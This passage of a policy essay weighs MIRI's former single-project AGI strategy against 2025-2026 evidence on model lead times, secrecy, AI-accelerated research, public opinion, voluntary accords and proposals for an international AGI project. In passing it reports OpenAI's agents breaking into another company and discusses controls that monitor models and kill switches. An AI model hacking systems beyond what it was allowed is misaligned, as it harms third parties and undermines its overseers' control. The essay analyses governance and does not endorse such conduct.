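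Better evidence could narrow the dispute. Budgets and plans from Google, Facebook and Microsoft between about 2010 and 2015 would show whether they meant to spend heavily on general AI before DeepMind and OpenAI pushed them to. A laboratory that had set out to build AGI and scaled up its models with no connection to any of these people would be strong evidence that the race would have started anyway. Companies that joined after ChatGPT are much weaker evidence, because they were following a product that already worked. Letters and emails from Legg, Hassabis, Thiel and Yudkowsky around 2010 would be the most useful documents for checking Dai's claim about MIRI. The trial made OpenAI's early correspondence public, but it did not deal with DeepMind's founding.

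## Whether one project could have gained and kept a long enough lead

MIRI's plan needed one careful project to be a year or two ahead of everyone else and to keep its code and main ideas secret for at least a year. In 2021 Yudkowsky guessed that the next developer would be between three months and two years behind the leader. Researchers have since begun to measure such gaps, and nearly all their estimates for 2025 and 2026 are shorter than a year.

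### How far ahead the leaders are

Most of the estimates compare closed models, which companies offer only as an online service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the engineer Sebastian Raschka tracks open-weight releases since May 2024. For each one, Raschka counts the days from the release of a closed model that had already reached the same score to the day the open weights became public. The scores come from a fixed version of an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose main index changes too often for comparisons over time.

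The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of the project. Most lags were between two and six months. Each lag is shortest on the day of release and grows until the next open-weight model appears. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December.

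Other methods give similar figures. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of three months on its Capabilities Index, a general measure of what models can do. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, found a gap of 4.4 months. Mozilla used data from METR, a nonprofit that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds the longest lag. Open models trailed by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide.

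Gaps among the leading companies are harder to measure, because the order changes with the test. In a September 2026 comparison in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, an OpenAI model came first on one set of software tasks and an Anthropic model on a broader index of practical work. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes him as writing that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That four-month delay was only a third of the minimum in MIRI's plan.

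All these lags are measured from a closed model's public release, which may come months after the developer first has the model. If the delay before release had always been as long as it was for Mythos, Raschka's typical range would be six to ten months. That is still less than MIRI wanted, and it is the lead over open-weight developers, not over the nearest closed-model developer.

A defender of the plan could object that what matters is how long a rival would take to build AGI, which benchmark scores don't measure. This objection has some merit. The researcher Nathan Lambert, whose views 4o4-ai summarises, thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. But rivals have copied new kinds of system quickly. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, as Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*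 recounts.

Not everyone can run the best AI models, even when the weights can be downloaded. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one common program for running it calls for at least eight of Nvidia's top chips. Tom's Hardware reported that the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader. The home hobbyists in Yudkowsky's 2021 scenario are therefore further behind than Raschka's figures suggest, though a company or an intelligence agency could afford the hardware.

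### The cost of competing

The hundred million dollars that Yudkowsky had in mind in 2006 would be a small budget for an AI project today. DeepSeek has reportedly raised more than $7 billion in one funding round, and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, about $2 billion, according to Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026). DeepSeek's round alone is more than 900 times what MIRI spent in 2020, yet both companies are still months behind the leaders.

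A single training run costs less than these sums suggest. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. A very rich donor could pay that, but would also have to pay for the researchers, the failed runs and the experiments that show which run is worth doing. Anthropic also uses a great deal of computing power to run its models as researchers. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) describes more than 30,000 research and engineering agents working at once inside the company.

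Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do, which supports the view that ideas matter more than computing power. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for research. OpenAI's models illustrate how much better algorithms can help. Developers first train a model to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does so. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 predicted text considerably better, with a loss of 0.876, but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning improved o1's score more than better text prediction improved GPT-4.5's.

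This helps a single project less than it seems to, because DeepSeek matched the method behind o1 in four months. A developer with more chips keeps that advantage after its rivals learn of it, but one with better ideas loses its advantage as others learn them. 4o4-ai reports that Lambert was surprised that the closed laboratories had not pulled further ahead, given their much greater computing power. The most likely explanation is that their methods spread.

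Steven Byrnes forecasts that superintelligence will need very little computing power. These figures don't refute him, because they all describe large language models and he expects a different kind of AI. Nate Soares made a milder version of the argument in a passage introducing *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, saying new insights had a decent chance of playing a big role over fifty years. If Byrnes is right, a small philanthropic group could have afforded to compete, but so could everyone else, and the group's lead would depend entirely on secrecy.

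### How ideas and models spread

In the *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky described a scale of disclosure that runs from a quiet internal result, through a public demonstration and a paper, to publishing the code and finally the model. Each step leaves the world less time before AGI and brings the researcher more prestige. He also doubted that a company could keep an idea secret if 150 of its employees knew it, since some of them would chat about it over a beer. He thought a project that became secretive only when AGI was plainly near would be too late, because rivals would by then need only about three more months.

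A follower can now learn from a leader in many ways, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls "drafting", after the cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind another. Followers can train their own models on the outputs of a better one (distillation), adopt efficiency gains that the leader has already proven, buy the same training material more cheaply, read the leader's blog posts, or use spies. Some ideas also spread through parties in San Francisco.

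ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow in this way. This suggests that perfect secrecy would roughly double the lead to just over a year, still short of the two years that Yudkowsky rated as adequate. That lead would also be only over Chinese companies, and the leading American company's nearest competitor is another American company.

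Distillation is especially hard to prevent because a company can't sell a model's answers without showing them to customers. In July 2026, within a week of Kimi K3's release, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese firms were illicitly distilling American models, and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using those firms' models. By the end of that week, @IT reports, 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter against restrictions on open models.

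A project that sold nothing would be much harder to imitate, but it would need another source of money. Donations on the scale MIRI received could not have covered the cost of competing, and selling products would have given rivals something to copy. MIRI's requirements for money and for closure are therefore in tension, and its 2017 documents don't address this.

Outright theft is another risk. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares, Anthropic said it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to better protect its weights from theft. In November Amodei said the delay was six weeks or more and was partly to improve alignment. Tech Trenches is sceptical because nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. If the company is telling the truth, it did not think its existing security was good enough for its next model. Yudkowsky's 2017 security requirements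 dealt with human staff, but a laboratory now also has to watch tens of thousands of AI agents that can reach its systems.

Mergers, which look attractive in models of the race, create a similar problem. Yudkowsky warned in 2017 that when a secure project joins a less secure one, the result is only as secure as the weaker partner. Two leading laboratories could extend their lead over everyone else by merging, then lose it through leaks from the less secure one.

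Developers keep some things secret, but they also have safety reasons to share. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published years of internal results on text prediction in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He acknowledged that the results would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the industry's need for common safety measures was more urgent. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures. A project as closed as the one MIRI described could not have exchanged results in this way.

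### Whether automated research could widen a lead

The best argument that a developer could still gain a long lead is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. A developer with slightly better AI could use it to advance faster than its rivals, then use the improved AI to advance faster still.

METR spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 looking for this effect at Anthropic, using internal data and about 15 staff interviews. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

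Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the present acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. People still direct most of the work. By Anthropic's measure, Claude has led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development since August and has taken part in more than 90 per cent.

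The estimate could be too high. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Employees told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has explained why an eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic writes need not speed up research eightfold. If half of a project's work is not coding, and nothing can replace it, then even instant coding can at most double the output. On the other hand, Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so it was not merely confirming its own forecast. METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about this several times and is not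 confident.

Whether acceleration widens a lead depends on who else accelerates. Suppose a developer is four months ahead and doubles its speed, while its nearest rival doesn't speed up. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old rate and the rival has made one. The rival would then need 16 months to reach the leader's current position, which is more than the one-year minimum in MIRI's plan.

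Now suppose the rival also doubles its speed when its own AI becomes good enough, four months after the leader did. It then reaches every milestone four months after the leader, so the lead in time stays the same. But at double speed, the leader makes as much progress in four months as it used to make in eight, so its AI is further ahead in ability than before. That would help a project that had deliberately limited its AI and still needed to outmatch everyone else's. The project would still have only four months to make its AI safe, though it could do more in that time if AI also sped up alignment research.

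The public evidence so far is consistent with followers accelerating too. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, both from the second half of 2026, were closer to the closed models at release than DeepSeek-R1 had been in early 2025. If Anthropic had doubled its speed over the past year and the open-weight developers had not, the gap should have grown by many months. Mozilla estimates that open models are actually improving faster, with the length of task they can handle doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models.

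This evidence is limited because it covers only released models. Much of the acceleration that METR found appears in models that Anthropic has not released, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Competitors can't distil a model they can't use, so a developer could keep its best AI for its own research, sell weaker versions, and build up a lead that no public benchmark would show. Even the developer might be slow to notice its lead. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

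Such a lead would still depend on secrecy. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (full statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If he is right, rivals could copy much of the advantage once they understood it. Some are already working on their own speed-ups. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028. A small charity would be worse placed than any of these companies, since it would need a frontier model and enough chips to run thousands of copies before it could begin.

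A compounding lead would also favor less careful developers. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones, and Amodei wants Congress to make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. If one laboratory alone waited 90 days, it would lose much of a several-month lead each time it trained a better model. A less careful rival would use its new model immediately. The faster AI research becomes, the more progress a laboratory forgoes with each day of waiting.

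## Whether governments and the public could have been persuaded instead

A rule that bound every developer would remove the penalty for waiting, since nobody could use the time to catch up. Only governments can impose such a rule. The last of the plan's six premises was that a single careful project was at least as good as any route through governments and the public, and MIRI planned on that basis until 2023. Since then, MIRI and many others have been trying to persuade governments and the public.

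### Yudkowsky's doubts about public fear

In the September 2021 chatroom discussion transcribed in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a participant asked Yudkowsky whether it was hopeless to make the public so afraid of AI research that every project became hard to run. Yudkowsky gave three reasons for doubt.

He thought fear might bring a delay of three months, or two years, but would lose a great deal of goodwill. He asked what the delay was for if everyone died at the end of it. Even if somebody then found a way to align AI, people might be too frightened to let any project use it. He also doubted that anyone could steer the fear, which he called a "big powerful uncontrollable thing". He expected officials to exploit it, perhaps by saying that AGI had to be a government project, or that their country must have it first "so it will be Good and we can Win". He thought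 a government project would be more hopeless than DeepMind and much harder to improve.

The participant answered that public dislike of human genetic manipulation had surely slowed that research by more than three months. Yudkowsky did not dispute the delay. He replied that nobody had directed the public's reaction, that it ruled out good uses along with bad ones, and that it drove the science into other countries.

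He said he was not dismissing the whole strategy, but he could not see how it would end in victory. At Andrew Critch's prompting, he added in a preface to the transcript that pessimism about coordination between AGI groups can be self-fulfilling, because people who think coordination is impossible won't try.

### What the public thinks

Serious campaigning began in 2023, when an open letter asked for a temporary pause in AI development, the heads of three leading laboratories signed a statement about the risk of extinction, and MIRI turned to advocacy. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

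The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It called for a ban on building superintelligence, whereas the 2023 letter had sought only a pause, a difference one signatory stressed in Asia Times. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists early signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. A secret project could not have met either condition, because outside scientists could not have checked its design and the public would not have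 known it existed.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025), a poll that the institute published alongside the Statement, surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read that "superhuman AI" might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that supporters expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks. Sixty-four per cent then said either that nobody should develop it or that nobody should do so before confirming that it was safe and controllable.

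Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have reached that figure by counting everyone except the 5 per cent who favoured fast, unregulated development. The pollsters classed 16 per cent of adults as content with development under current conditions and another 16 per cent as ambiguous.

Three polls in 2026 gave broadly similar results. One was *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. YouGov asked about the speed of AI progress, and the firm Data for Progress asked about a bill in Congress, as Common Dreams reported.

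| Date and sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Forced choices between mandatory safety and security standards and other policies | Mandatory standards won every time |
| July 2026, American adults | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly, 24% about right, 2% too slowly |
| September 2026, more than 1,300 likely voters | Support for a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |

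Most Republicans agreed with most Democrats on the last two questions. But few of these respondents had to weigh the drawbacks of a ban, and some of their views count against one. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 59 per cent thought competition with other countries was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 67 per cent expected somebody to build it. Voters also disagree about who should be in charge. In a Fox News poll in December 2025, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress.

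Politicians have been slower to commit. Axios asked likely Democratic presidential candidates about a pause, and none gave a direct answer (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026).

### What the companies have promised

Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. Some developers also promised to stop if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes such promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and says that none of the three companies had taken meaningful steps to back them up.

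In July 2026 many frontier AI lab employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on the technical and political means of controlling how fast automated AI research advances. They warned that this research could soon outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the full text and lists 1,224 signatures. Willison (2026) gives the number as 1,324 by 2 August.

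The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and both companies endorsed the letter. One early count suggested that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, but only 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff.

The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Soares called this soft-pedalling. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 per cent, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, somebody would close it at once. Mowshowitz would have gone further himself, but he thought stronger wording would have lost the letter important signatures.

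The four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI.

The Accord fills one page. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of oversight:

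- controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board

The president called this "self-policing", and the Accord suggests only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method.

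The Accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the six companies have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have the board committee meet. No date applies to the auditors' findings, and none of the four layers limits how quickly a company may train more powerful models.

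### What governments have required

The US government has shown that it can get an advanced model off the market within hours. On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

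Officials needed no new law or public campaign to order the suspension of access to Fable 5. But they were apparently worried about foreigners and hackers, not about losing control of AI. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details, and that the company understood the concern to be a trick for getting round Fable's safeguards against misuse. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts. It added that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models. Even that would not have stopped companies from training new models and using them internally.

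Some American states have passed more lasting rules. Crowell & Moring describe state laws that require companies to publish transparency plans and report critical incidents. The Illinois law also requires safety audits. Congress is considering similar requirements in the FRONTIER Act. These rules could expose a dangerous project, but they don't limit what it may build.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and commit the United States to seeking international agreements. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison. When the sponsors unveiled the bill in September 2026, it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*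 (2026). Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that Trump had already rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

### Whether anyone has slowed down

The slowdowns so far have been short, and companies have imposed them on themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, while it made its research systems more secure. Its largest planned training run was still on hold (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). On 28 August, however, it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, which it released to the public the following week (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

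Anthropic is delaying the training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, and Amodei has said he will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January. He has also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security work. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that smaller-scale research continues and will make up part of the lost time.

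METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. At that speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old rate. Campaigners have therefore won much attention, many voluntary promises and a few binding rules about disclosure and audits, but have not measurably slowed the field.

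### How his three objections have fared

Yudkowsky's low estimate of the delay still looks reasonable, since both pauses are shorter than the three months he started from. But a delay may be more useful now than it was in 2021. One commentator Mowshowitz quotes used to think slowing down was pointless, because an extra year at the time of GPT-2, an early language model, would have changed nothing. The commentator now thinks six more months might decide the outcome, after seeing how much AI agents speed up the best alignment researchers. Yudkowsky doesn't share that hope, but he would use a delay to make people more intelligent before anyone attempts alignment.

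The loss of goodwill that he feared has not happened on any large scale either. Many of the people warning about AI work for the laboratories. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10 per cent.

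His second objection, that nobody can steer public fear, has held up less well. Much of the anger about AI in the 2026 election season was about data centres near people's homes, which has little to do with alignment. But loss of control is the main reason given in the Sanders bill, and its proposals for a ban at home and agreements abroad are nearly what MIRI now wants. Campaigners can evidently steer some of the public's fear, though they can't yet influence how governments respond to it.

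The prediction about winning has held up best. Trump made an argument about China, and Joel Thayer, an adviser at the America First Policy Institute, praised the Accord in Townhall partly because it avoids stalling American development while China advances. Public fear has not led to a government AGI project, though people have proposed national projects for other reasons.

However, this objection is odd coming from a defender of the single-project strategy. An official who says that "we" must have AGI first so that it will be good is making the strategy's central argument on behalf of a state. Companies can reach the same conclusion without a frightened public. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival will be as responsible.

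### Whether the effort should have started earlier

Critics of the old strategy can point out how much happened once people tried persuasion. Wei Dai recommended publicising the dangers in 2004, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that winning over a majority would take decades. MIRI made persuasion a priority only in 2023. By the end of 2026, most voters polled favoured strict limits, a bill proposed a ban, and the heads of the main laboratories were asking for rules. The US government took more than fourteen years to ban funding for gain-of-function research after its first dispute over it. At that pace, a campaign begun in 2023 would succeed in about 2037, while one begun in 2009 would already have succeeded.

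An early start might also have met less resistance. Homeland Security Newswire observes that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, but commercial rivals rarely do. It cites as a success the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists did much to keep research on new DNA techniques from outpacing their knowledge of safety. Around 2010, hardly anyone's fortune depended on AGI, so a similar agreement would have required people to give up far less than it would today. Even a voluntary slowdown is now legally risky, because plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits accusing companies of coordinating to "pace" AI.

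Critics can also cite the pacing letter, whose signatories complain that the world lacks the tools to slow AI down deliberately. A few specialists could have begun designing inspections and drafting agreements years earlier without frightening anyone, and MIRI had about enough staff for that. In 2010 these specialists might have prepared for the wrong technology, since few people foresaw that AI would depend on enormous data centres. By the late 2010s, when MIRI was instead expanding its confidential research, they would have known better what inspectors needed to watch.

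Defenders answer that the arguments had been available for years and that people listened only once there were working systems. The order of events supports them. Public campaigning grew quickly after ChatGPT, and the pacing letter appeared about a week after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. Earlier publicity might also have done harm, since warnings about the power of AGI had already interested some people in building it. A developer determined to continue can still do so, because the Accord is voluntary, the bill has not passed, the companies can end their own pauses whenever they like, and none of these measures binds a Chinese laboratory.

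The defenders are probably right that a mass campaign in 2010 would have failed, and the critics are probably right that quieter preparation was worth the small effort. Neither point settles premise 6, which compares two routes. Three years of public advocacy have not produced a halt, and MIRI's three years of confidential research did not produce an aligned AI. But the advocacy has at least left laws, drafts and allies that other people can use.

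Evidence from 2005 to 2020 could narrow the disagreement. Letters to officials, meeting notes and replies would show whether governments refused to listen or hardly anyone asked. MIRI's budgets would show how much it spent on finding out whether governments would listen. Obama's reasons for not acting on Musk's 2015 warning would be especially useful, because Musk was someone a president would agree to meet.

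Old opinion polls would help too, if any described superintelligence as fully as Bryson Gillette did and asked whether anyone should build it. A large majority against it in 2010 would mean that the public could oppose superintelligence before capable systems existed. Yudkowsky's own account of genetic manipulation suggests this is possible, since he thought the public had been very unfavourable to it from the start. But people may object to altering babies more readily than to writing software, and only evidence about AI from those years could show whether they would have opposed superintelligence as early.

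## Proposals for one international AGI project

Besides restraining AI companies, governments could agree to build AGI together and forbid anyone else to build it. Such a project would keep MIRI's idea that one careful developer should finish first, but a treaty would hold back its competitors, and several states would share control of the result.

Two groups have designed a single international AGI project in some detail, and Demis Hassabis has sketched a third design. Other plans called "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, would only give scientists shared computers and data, and wouldn't stop anyone from building AGI. CERN's own AI work is similarly modest. *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026) reports that CERN and the company Mistral want to train a model on billions of simulated particle collisions, partly to help physicists identify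 particles.

### One laboratory and a ban everywhere else

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a treaty that would make one secure laboratory the only place in the world where anyone could legally develop advanced AI. Every state could join. The process might begin with national bans in the United States and a few other countries that oversee most of the work.

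The treaty would limit how much computing power anyone outside the laboratory could use to train a model. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations. Cloud-computing companies, which already measure their customers' training runs, would have to block larger ones, and member states would check on one another. Members would also keep a register of advanced chips and refuse to sell chips or the equipment for making them to states that stayed out or broke the rules. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, argues that the limit would let the laboratory do its research without being drawn into a race.

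The laboratory would first try to match the abilities of existing models such as GPT-4 using designs it could prove safe. It would then gradually make its systems more capable, and stop and wait for a breakthrough whenever it couldn't prove the next one safe. Its first products would be scientific discoveries made with narrow AI, perhaps including a cure for cancer, because a discovery costs almost nothing to share with every member. Later, general-purpose systems might do much of the world's work, and members would divide the gains. Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rules, and they set aside the question of whether states would agree to the plan.

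### A consortium like Intelsat

Forethought, a research organisation, models its proposal on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) makes the historical case, and its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns that case into a draft treaty. The second paper's author describes it as work in progress and doesn't currently plan to pursue this line of research.

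The consortium would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries could buy in later. Taiwan would not be a founder, which might make China more willing to join. The consortium would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise manage.

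The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that kept the rules, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies could buy shares but not vote. The United States could therefore settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

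Two physical safeguards would back up the voting rules. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for every data centre. If technically possible, the consortium would also encrypt its models and divide the pieces among the nine founders, so that at least six would have to agree before anyone could reassemble a model.

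The main idea of the consortium proposed in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give America's partners real influence over a few decisions and leave the daily running to the United States. Member countries would need permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations. Countries outside the consortium that kept to the same limit would get a share of the profits, cheap access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that exceeded the limit would lose all trade in AI. Another note in the series suggests restricting only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, and leaving developers free to build AI that helps with forecasting or ethical thinking. According to the note, this may not be technically possible.

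### Hassabis's CERN for the last steps

When an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one, he said he thought he would (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). He said he had always dreamed of an international equivalent of CERN, where the best minds would work with philosophers, social scientists and economists on the final steps to AGI. He added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed on some minimum standards.

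Hassabis did not explain who would own the result or what would happen to a country that refused to join. If everyone joined, there would be no outsiders to provoke, and the philosophers might catch some of the mistakes that worry Wei Dai. But the proposal depends on an agreement that Hassabis didn't know how to get.

In July he proposed a more modest plan, which didn't include a joint laboratory. His essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for an American standards body, funded mostly by the industry. Companies would voluntarily submit their most advanced models to it up to 30 days before release. Models could later be required to pass its tests before being sold in the United States, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough.

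### Whether a treaty could protect the lead

A treaty project could be slow for as long as the ban held, whereas MIRI's project had to be a year or two faster than everyone else. In 2017 Yudkowsky imagined a global Manhattan Project that could spend ten extra years on alignment because "something keeps other AGI projects from arising", but he didn't say what that would be. The limits on computing power are meant to prevent those other projects.

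The proposed limits don't fit the AI industry of 2026. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, 10²⁴ operations cost about $1.4 million. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30 organisations could probably gather enough chips to train the best models of 2023, but far more could spend $1.4 million, and inspectors would have to watch them all. Forethought's limit is too high. According to Anthropic, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than a tenth of the computing power this limit allows, so a company could have trained similar models outside the consortium without permission.

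Both proposals would lower the limit as algorithms improve. Each reduction would apply the limit to more ordinary businesses, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that it may eventually become unworkable. Steven Byrnes expects this to happen early, since he thinks one consumer graphics chip could be enough to train a human-level AI. If he is right, an international project would be in the same position as MIRI and would have to finish first in secret. But if AGI needs large data centres, a treaty offers a longer lead than any private project could get on its own.

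Besides the ban, Forethought wants the consortium to outspend everyone, get decisively ahead and then slow down at the most dangerous points, when even a few months' pause could be very valuable. The largest training run might cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments could help by ordering chips years in advance and commissioning power stations. Forethought admits that all this would bring AGI sooner, but accepts that in return for more control over when to stop. The founders of several AI companies made the same trade-off, which is worthwhile here only if the consortium does stop.

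### Secrecy and hidden safety problems

A treaty does less to solve the secrecy problem. MAGIC's laboratory would keep its machines off the internet, monitor its scientists' private lives, tell them only what they need to know, and send them to prison for leaks. These rules closely resemble Yudkowsky's 2017 requirements, but they would cover people from many countries, some of which spy on one another. Forethought concedes that more participants could make security harder, though it expects governments to protect secrets better than companies do.

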